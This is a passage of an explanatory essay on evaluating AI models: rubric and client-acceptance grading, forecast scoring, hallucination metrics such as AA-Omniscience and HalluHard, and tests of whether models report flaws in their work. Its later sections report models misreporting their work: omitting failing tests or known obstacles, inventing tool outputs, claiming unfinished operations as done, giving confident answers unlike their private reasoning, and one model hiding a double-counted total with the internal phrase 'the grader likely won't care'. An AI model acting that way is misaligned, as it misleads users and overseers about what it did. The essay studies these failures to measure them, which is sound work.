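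The same kind of reversal occurs outside law. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Opus 5.5 passed one more of the 122 tasks than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% to 42.6%) but scored lower on partial credit (71.6% to 73.1%).

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by physicians. The weighting of criteria is especially important in medicine. If a patient describes chest pain spreading to the left arm, an answer might explain the possible causes accurately, suggest questions for a doctor and have a kind tone, but never tell the patient to call an ambulance. With ten equally weighted criteria, that answer could score 90%. An evaluator can prevent this by making the failure to advise calling an ambulance a blocker, as FrontierCode does for code that a maintainer would refuse.

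Even a careful rubric covers only what its author thought of, so an agent might find a tenth problem in the contracts and get no credit for it. A rubric that lists what the work should contain may also miss things that shouldn't be there, so the current version of Artificial Analysis's legal test checks separately for invented material. A long list of criteria can also be a poor measure of whether a model can identify what matters most, since the lawyer who wrote the list has already decided what to look for.

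### Whether a client would accept the work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried grading freelance projects with rubrics but abandoned them. They found that work, especially design work, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Their evaluators instead judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the work they had paid for.

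The index has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Most come from freelancers who had already done the job for a client. The average project took 28.9 hours, about four times as long as a GDPval task. Three evaluators each read the brief, compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether it is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

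At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was last with 0.8%. The client would have rejected nearly everything that either of them produced. Mazeika and colleagues also published Elo ratings, by which Manus would still beat Gemini in about 64% of comparisons.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, well above GDPval's 71%, but agreement was easy because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random, without opening the files, would agree 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure therefore shows little about whether evaluators agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

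Many of the early failures had little to do with judgement. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, which anyone who opened the file would have noticed. As such faults become rarer, more of the remaining rejections should depend on taste and on what the client meant.

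The rate has risen quickly. Less than eight months after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%. The newer agents also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it doesn't test whether an agent asks a good question before working for 30 hours on the wrong design.

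#### Research papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, applied the same idea to science. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented processors to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

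The agent did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in its harness. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors, but it didn't. However, the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent's choices were the main problem. For one paper, about the personas of language models, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. For the other, about how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike the data it was built for, the agent tried six measurements of its own design, found that none helped, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In both runs the agent stopped with more than half of its budget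 for model usage unspent, even though its papers hadn't met its own standard.

A second copy of the model reviewed each of the agent's drafts and never accepted one. These reviews included many of the objections that the human authors later raised, but they also included minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It usually added a caveat or narrowed a claim when it should have collected better data or started again.

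Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. It even dropped its more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. These papers are a good example of work that fails without fabrication. They also show that whether an error of judgement counts as subtle depends a great deal on who is checking. The faults were obvious to people who had spent months on the same question, but one automated reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

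The study has only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. METR mixed in human patches, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't include any human-written papers, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviewers were. Conference reviewing is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions. But noise is unlikely to explain two scores this low, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced similar failures. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested.

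#### The expert exercises with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic found failures of judgement in its biology exercises with Mythos 5.2, which suggests that a newer model has similar weaknesses. thezvi also quotes the overall finding that the model is very capable at literature review and computational analysis but "poorly calibrated" about novelty and which technical details matter.

Kirgis and colleagues found the same division. The model can gather the material and do the calculations, but it gives too much importance to the wrong things. The cited papers may all exist and the calculations may all be correct, so a fact-checker would find no errors. To find the fault, a reviewer must know the field well enough to recognise that the idea is old.

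The participants viewed the model much more favourably. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. They may well have been right, but graders had never given a team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model can save people a lot of time and still leave them with a plan that wouldn't work, and a survey of satisfied users would show only the time saved.

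According to the card, earlier models had these failures too, so it doesn't show that errors of judgement have replaced an older kind of error. Judgement may be improving more slowly than everything else.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Some judgements become checkable if one waits. A model can give a probability that a court will rule for the plaintiff or that a product will ship by June, and an evaluator can compare it with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

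Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The survey by Kirgis and colleagues is a small example in which people made the forecasts. Before the experiment, the respondents' median estimate was a 30% chance that the agent's work would earn at least a weak acceptance. It didn't, so that forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09. They gave a 60% chance that the agent would at least produce something of interest to the original authors. It did, so that forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. The average is 0.125, which is better than always saying 50%, but two questions are far too few to show skill. If a model answered the same questions in advance for a few hundred experiments, its score would be informative.

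A forecaster can get a low Brier score without knowing anything about the individual cases. If an event happens 10% of the time, predicting 10% every time scores 0.09. An evaluator should therefore also report the score from always predicting the base rate. Two models' scores are comparable only if the models answered the same questions at the same time. The questions must be about events after the model's training ended, and a model with web access must not be able to look up the answers.

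Evaluators can also score a model's forecasts about its own work. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5 to end each submission with a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the work was correct, followed the instructions and was well formatted. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 90 for each of ten submissions and experts accept six. Its Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50 every time or the 0.24 it would get by giving 60. The work is equally good whichever number the model gives, but 60 gives the user a better idea of how much checking to do.

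Outcome scoring is valuable because nobody's taste affects the result, but it is limited because most decisions aren't forecasts. A good decision can turn out badly through luck, and a shop owner who renews her lease never sees how moving would have turned out. A model might also forecast every event on a list correctly but fail to notice that the list left out the one event that mattered to the user.

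### What users say about GPT-6.2 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it claimed that the model did demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, collected users' November reactions to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and concluded that the newer model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. By his account, it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

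The people who praised Astra mostly had hard technical problems. One said it had finished a maths project after two months of work with Opus 5.5. Several others recommended it for code review, or as a subagent doing a narrow job under another model's supervision. The harshest criticism came from Every, a company whose 30-person team tested Astra before release on its own coding, writing and design work. Nobody on the team who tried it switched back to it. The team found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish, and called it a step back for writing. Another user thought it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models at coding, but had worse judgement and wrote much more clearly.

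Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of this when he said the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". The critics had a slightly different complaint, that the models failed to do what the user meant, and a model can be pleasant and still fail at that.

Some test results point the other way. On the alignment tasks in SemiAnalysis's GDPx, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 only 9.3%, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Knowing when to ask is part of judgement. Astra also came first on TasteVal, which is meant to measure taste in choosing experiments, though Mowshowitz suspects it tests experimental design instead. He also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, tests with model graders would overstate its judgement, but the users' comments can't establish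 that.

Reports like these can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people used Astra without trouble and said nothing. People who post about a model also tend to be delighted or annoyed, and most of them don't give their prompts, harness or effort setting. Many had spent months learning how to phrase requests for Claude, so a different model might misinterpret their requests at first mostly because of the phrasing. One user said that Astra had been almost unusable until an update, so two people who disagree may have used different versions. Every's report deserves more weight than a typical post because a whole team used the model on real work, but Every does a lot of writing, so its experience may not be a good guide for an engineering firm.

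The reports are still useful for deciding what to test. Benchmarks rarely include vague requests, so users may be the first to notice that a model handles them badly. This would not be hard to check. An evaluator could collect 100 short requests from colleagues. Before seeing any output, each colleague would privately write down what they want and what would make the result useless. Astra and a rival would then do the work, each allowed to ask one question, and the colleagues would judge the unlabelled results against their own notes. If Astra did as well as its rival on full instructions but much worse on the short requests, the complaint would be justified.

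## How to measure invented facts

Facts are easier to test than judgement, because an evaluator can collect questions with known answers and count the mistakes. OpenAI has long used two such tests. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short-answer questions on many subjects, and PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people. These tests should show whether models invent fewer facts than they used to, which is the first half of the hypothesis, but the answer depends on which rate one looks at.

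### Right, wrong and unanswered

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying it doesn't know. Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and the abstention rate is the share it declines. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

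Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 75% (30 ÷ 40) | 10% (5 ÷ 50) |

A release post that reported only accuracy would put Model A first, although it gave six times as many wrong answers.

Something similar happened with o3. OpenAI reported in the model's April 2025 system card that o3 answered 59% of PersonQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. If the remaining questions went unanswered, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, which led to more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

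OpenAI's hallucination rate here is evidently a share of all questions. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results would give rates of about 80% for o3 and 30% for o1. Readers therefore can't compare a hallucination rate in a system card with one on a leaderboard without checking what each is a percentage of.

Tests of this kind also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, whether the model made up a date or confused two people with the same name.

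### The AA-Omniscience index

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, combined right and wrong answers into one score for Artificial Analysis:

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores 0. Model A scores 30 and Model B scores 45, so the index reverses their order.

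The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. The models have no search or other tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Even so, only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

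The hallucination rate alone is even easier to do well on. In August 2026, the model with the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knew few of the answers and declined nearly every question.

Accuracy and hallucination can rise together, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Out of every 100 questions, it got 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong, so its index score didn't change.

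#### The current leaders

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Those results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 54 may no longer be the highest score.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Carbon led the index because it gave fewer wrong answers. Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes Carbon's score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts, but Carbon lost most of its points by abstaining or answering only in part, which a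 user can work around much more easily than a confident wrong answer.

Tom's Hardware also presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the index with the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family, had the lowest rate, at 4%. Voss (2026) makes a similar mistake in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, giving Carbon roughly the rate that Artificial Analysis lists for Argon. Google claims that Carbon makes fewer unsupported statements than Argon. This could also be true, because recalling facts without tools is a different task from writing a long answer using sources.

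### Why a test may reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary tests encourage models to invent answers. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so if it didn't learn the date in training, it must either guess or admit it doesn't know. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If developers train and select models to do well on such tests, they will tend to get models that guess.

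The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets k ÷ (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

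k = t ÷ (1 − t).

A wrong answer loses 3 points at a confidence threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, so that the model is told how heavily mistakes are penalised. AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. That may be enough for a quiz, but a lawyer who cites a case needs to be much surer.

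The choice of penalty can decide which model comes first. These are approximate scores for Carbon and Fable 5.1 on version 1.1, using the same answers each time:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | none | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 18 | −130 |

Fable comes out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. But the table is a little unfair to Fable, because the test's instructions don't include a 75% or 90% threshold, and it might have abstained more often if they did.

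It is debatable how much the tests are to blame. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to a group of answers, but only half of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model would answer all of those questions and lose an average of one point on each. Training with penalties may improve a model's confidence estimates, but the formula assumes they are already accurate.

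Results since AA-Omniscience appeared have been mixed. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that GPT-5.5, released five months later, still had a hallucination rate of 86%. This is consistent with the view of Kalai and colleagues, who would expect one new test to make little difference while most others still reward guesses. But Google's low rates show that a developer can reduce guessing even while most benchmarks reward it.

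The argument also fits short questions better than long answers. A model that writes 20 sentences about a medical guideline has to decide how much detail to give and which statements to qualify, as well as whether to answer at all. A single penalty for a wrong final answer gives it little guidance on detail or qualifications.

Penalties for wrong answers can also be too heavy. A model that declines every difficult question is no help with them, however rarely it is wrong. Artificial Analysis now scores accuracy and avoidance of hallucination separately in its Intelligence Index, at 10% and 5% of the total. A model that never answered would get none of the 10% but all of the 5%.

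### What the system cards report

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a result much like o3's. Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that on launch day OpenAI changed the model's hallucination rate in the release post from 4.2% to 2%. It also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, and kept changing the metric afterwards. OpenAI said the fixes made the numbers its best estimate of how the available models perform. Astra hallucinated 66% less than Sol by the original figures and 79% less by the revised ones. Astra looks much better than Sol either way, but the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

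Neither pair can be compared with o3's 33% on PersonQA. The only subsection of the hallucination chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged. Such cases are closer to real use than quiz questions, but they can favour a new model. If users flagged an older model's mistakes, the test consists of questions that the older model is known to have failed, and even a new model that was no better overall would probably get some of them right.

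OpenAI released its next card in November, with GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Leaving out obstacles is different from inventing facts about the world, and neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience would detect these omissions.

### Inventions that survive a web search

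Many people now use models that can search the web, which makes short factual questions much easier. GPT-5 with search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions are faulty. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) therefore built HalluHard, a test that remains difficult when the model can search.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. A model grader picks out individual claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming,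 the grader looks for packages, functions and options that don't exist, and counts a response as hallucinated if it contains any.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 53.8%. Search reduced these to 30.2% and 38.2%. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases.

These figures don't measure the error rate of an ordinary conversation. Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and half of the research questions are about papers with no more than 30 citations. The grading is also strict. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a citation can fail because of a wrong year.

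The results for research questions show which inventions search removes. Fan and colleagues report how many claims failed in total and how many failed because of the citation itself. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of claims that cited a real source which didn't support them:

| Share of claims | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
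| Source doesn't exist as cited | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Source exists but doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| All hallucinated claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |

Search eliminated roughly four in five faulty citations for both models. It halved Opus's unsupported claims about real sources but hardly reduced GPT-5.2's.

Part of the difference may come from the sources the models chose. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which the models often couldn't open because they were PDFs. A model that can read only a paper's title and abstract can get the citation right and still have to guess what the paper found. Better access to documents might fix many of these errors.

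In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly and was right that its questions cover diverse topics. It also said that they test "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Anyone who checked only the title and authors would have missed this error.

The pattern is similar in programming, where models invented functions and options more often than whole packages. For example, a model might call `json.loads`, a real Python function, with an option named `ignore_comments`, which doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that models have seen the names of packages and papers far more often than the details, because the names appear all over the web and the details mostly in the full documents. Invented options are easier to notice than false summaries of papers, because an invented option tends to cause an error when the program runs.

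On questions that required citations, models did worse in longer conversations. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared in later turns. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in long calculations when models saw their own earlier mistakes. An evaluator who tests only single questions will miss these repeats.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist, such as a mountain called Everbriar, and others about real but obscure works of art and research papers. The models were more likely to abstain when the artwork or paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Perhaps the training data contains just enough about a real but obscure paper for a model to guess instead of abstaining. Asking about an imaginary mountain is therefore too easy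 a test, because a model that passes it may still invent details about a real but obscure paper.

### How far fabrication has fallen

Models now fabricate less when recalling facts from memory, though published hallucination rates often suggest the opposite. Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it didn't get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. This table shows that share for older and newer models from three developers, using accuracy figures from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Where a source gives the index score instead of the hallucination rate, the rate is calculated from that score.

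| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than their predecessors, even though their hallucination rates rose. They answered more questions correctly, but when they didn't have the right answer, they were more likely than their predecessors to guess instead of declining to answer. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers to these questions than GPT-5, which counts against Money.it's conclusion, based on GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate, that frontier models aren't improving. Money.it's other claim, that the models are becoming more confident when they are wrong, has some support.

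Google's improvement differs in that it came mostly from Carbon abstaining more often. Carbon's result comes from the newer set of questions, but Fable 5.1 scored about the same on both sets (43 and 46), so the change of questions is unlikely to explain Carbon's fall from 40% to 5%. Other developers may not follow, because users may find a model less helpful if it abstains more often.

Models still make up facts outside the tests, too. According to Voss, a public tracker listed about 200 US court cases with citations invented by AI in mid-2025, and 1,598 by June 2026. Voss's mistake about Carbon is a reason to treat the figure with care, and the rise may reflect more lawyers using AI and more judges checking citations. The figure doesn't measure how often a current model invents a case, but it does show that people still act on invented names and citations often enough to matter.

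The evidence that fabrication has moved from citations to what the sources say is suggestive but not conclusive. In HalluHard, the share of hallucinated research claims that cite a real source rises with search from 54% to 76% for Opus 4.5 and from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2. The share rises mainly because faulty citations nearly disappear, not because unsupported claims about real sources become more common, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis. But this compares the same models with and without search, so it doesn't show a change over time. To show that, an evaluator would have to run older and newer models on the same questions and report both kinds of failure separately.

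The remaining errors take much longer to check. A reader can often expose an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to learn that it doesn't support the claim. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from HalluHard by hand, because they first had to understand the papers.

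## How to test whether a model reports the flaws in its own work

Someone who gives an agent a six-hour coding job often reads little besides its closing summary. If the summary leaves out a failing test, she may first hear about the fault from a customer instead of fixing it before anyone uses the program. A model that makes as many mistakes as its predecessor but reports more of them is therefore an improvement.

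A flaw can go unreported because the model didn't notice it, or because the model noticed it and left it out. Anthropic argues in the Opus 4.8 system card that the first explanation fitted early Claude models and that the second is increasingly likely for newer ones, perhaps because they focus too narrowly on the task. If so, more capable models won't automatically write more complete summaries. An evaluator can look into this by asking a direct question after the summary, such as whether every test passed. If the model then names a failing test, it had the information but left it out of the summary.

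### What "four times less likely" means

In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.8 was "around four times less likely than its predecessor" to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The release post gives no underlying rates, but the system card describes a test that is probably the source of the figure.

Anthropic starts with records of coding sessions that weren't fully successful. In these sessions, tests fail, or the agent has left out a requested feature or made a design decision without approval. The tester puts the record into the model's conversation history, as if the model had done the work, and adds a message asking for a summary. The message may be neutral or congratulate the model on a great job, but it doesn't ask whether anything went wrong. The model fails if its summary doesn't mention the important problems.

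Opus 4.8 failed in 3.7% of cases. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that only a few organisations could use at the time, failed in 27.6%. The card calls this a fivefold fall, but the ratio of the two figures is about 7.5. It describes the fall from Opus 4.7 as almost as large but shows that model's rate only in a chart. If the "four times" in the release post comes from this test, Opus 4.7 failed in about 15% of cases.

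The rates matter because falls from 40% to 10% and from 4% to 1% are both fourfold, but in 1,000 flawed sessions the first means 300 more honest summaries and the second means 30. A fall from 15% to 3.7% means about 113 more. At a rate of 10%, one flawed session in ten comes with a clean summary, so the user still has to check everything important herself. At 1%, she might reasonably rely on the summary for routine work.

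She also needs to know how often sessions contain flaws, which this test doesn't measure. If 200 in 1,000 sessions contain flaws, Opus 4.8 would leave about seven unreported. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* summarises the claim as "four times fewer uncaught code flaws", which a reader could easily take to mean the code has fewer flaws.

Opus 4.8 did not write the code in the test either, although the wording of the release post suggests it did. This probably makes the test easier. A model that misreads a requirement while programming is likely to misread it again while summarising, but it is less likely to share a misunderstanding that came from elsewhere. The test sessions are also shorter than many of the real sessions in which Anthropic sees the problem. Anthropic still considers the improvement genuine, and the gap is large enough to make that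 plausible.

Part of the gain over Opus 4.7 may come from a change in training. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic left out the business-skills component of Opus 4.7's training after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty.

The choice of comparison model matters here too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) relays the next result, a rate of 4.6% for Fable 5 against 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and calls it an "order-of-magnitude gain". But less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 3.7% for Opus 4.8. If both figures come from the same test, Fable 5 did no better than Anthropic's previous release.

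### The tests in the Opus 5 card

The July card for Claude Opus 5 has no code-summary test in its honesty section, but it includes new versions of three other tests from the Opus 4.8 card.

To test whether a model reports flawed results uncritically, Anthropic gives the model a dataset and a small program for analysing it. Either the data has a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the program handles bad data unreasonably. For example, if three thermometers read 19, 20 and 21 degrees and the program records a broken fourth one as zero, it will report an average of 15 degrees, although the working thermometers average 20. A good answer points this out. Anthropic scores the quality of the investigation and counts how often the model reports a false number. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 identified the problem every time. When earlier models failed, they had usually noticed that the program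 was questionable but reported its number anyway. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this.

The overconfidence test uses a command-line tool that the model hasn't seen in training. A teammate supplies a command that wouldn't have worked and asks for something similar. Because running the command could change the system, the model should read the documentation first. On a scale from 1 to 5, Opus 5 scored near the maximum and beat every earlier model. The test covers only one careless habit, so a high score doesn't show that the model is well calibrated in general.

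In the test for lazy investigation, a computing job keeps failing and the evidence is confusing. A hasty model might take a machine out of service when a proper check would show that it is healthy. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem, but the right decision is always to do nothing, so a model that never acted would also get full marks. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

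The earlier version tested thoroughness more directly. Anthropic asked the model what value a program would use for one of its settings. A function elsewhere silently capped the value, so a call with 500 might run with 100, and the model could discover this only by tracing the value through several files. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time.

| Test | Opus 4.8 card (May) | Opus 5 card (July) |
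|---|---|---|
| Reporting flawed results | No false numbers | Every problem identified |
| Overconfidence | Near-perfect on two versions | Near-perfect on one version, with a new scale |
| Lazy investigation | No errors in tracing code | No errors in deciding not to act |
| Summarising flawed code | 3.7% failure rate | Not in the honesty section |

Opus 5 had almost no room to improve on the first three tests. Anthropic left out the one test where the result could have moved in either direction, so readers can't tell whether the 3.7% rose or fell. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since its automated audit covers similar behaviour.

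A perfect score is also hard to interpret without the sample size, because a model with no failures in 50 cases could still have a true failure rate of about 6%. The captions for the three tests above don't give sample sizes. The Opus 5 card does give one (904 prompts) for MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Opus 5 did so slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models. Anthropic described the May versions of the three tests as "toy" evaluations, too short to predict behaviour well in the long sessions where these faults are most likely.

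### Answers that sound surer than the reasoning

Despite the near-perfect score on overconfidence, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The testers identified these cases by comparing the private reasoning the model writes before it answers with what it told the user. Software built on Opus 4.8 summarised roughly 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

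In one transcript, a model works on a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it recalled that the answer to such puzzles is commonly B and, still unsure, decided to "go with B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals on the cube's faces consistent where the edges meet, though the transcript contains no such analysis. B may be correct, in which case checking it against an answer key would not reveal that the model misreported how it chose its answer.

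More rarely, the final answer differed from the one in the model's private reasoning. When asked how likely a program was to compile, the model settled on 0.85 repeatedly before reporting 0.82 without explanation.

It is hard to say how common this is because the card gives no rate, most of the cases were mathematical, and all came from training, where a lucky guess may earn credit. The private text is also an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found seriously misleading accounts of a calculation in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one, the model calculated 3,300 for an accounting question that didn't list that answer. It chose 3,600 and left out the figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

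In another case, an early version of Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. Its reasoning included a plan to note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without a note. At that point, a tool Anthropic was using to translate the model's internal activity into short phrases produced "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader.

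Anthropic's staff and outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release both described overconfident claims that the model later retracted, and both had seen it fabricate data. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 concluded that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and withdrew them, and that Opus 5 could pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. Anthropic revised the draft and plans new measures of overconfidence. The users' reports don't include counts, but they are better evidence about ordinary use than a test of one careless habit.

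### False reports of finished work

The worst summary reports an unfinished job as finished. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes experiments in which agents ran into obstacles in their environment. Some didn't disclose their failures and even claimed to have completed operations they hadn't performed. The paper compares this to employees hiding bad news from their managers.

Anthropic runs a simple version of this test by asking a model to run code, read a file or query a database without giving it a tool to do so. The model should reply that it has no such tool. It fails if it invents the output, as o3 did when it claimed to have checked a prime number with a program. On 500 such prompts, Opus 4.8 did best of the Claude models tested. The comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6, though, because Anthropic built the set from prompts that model had failed.

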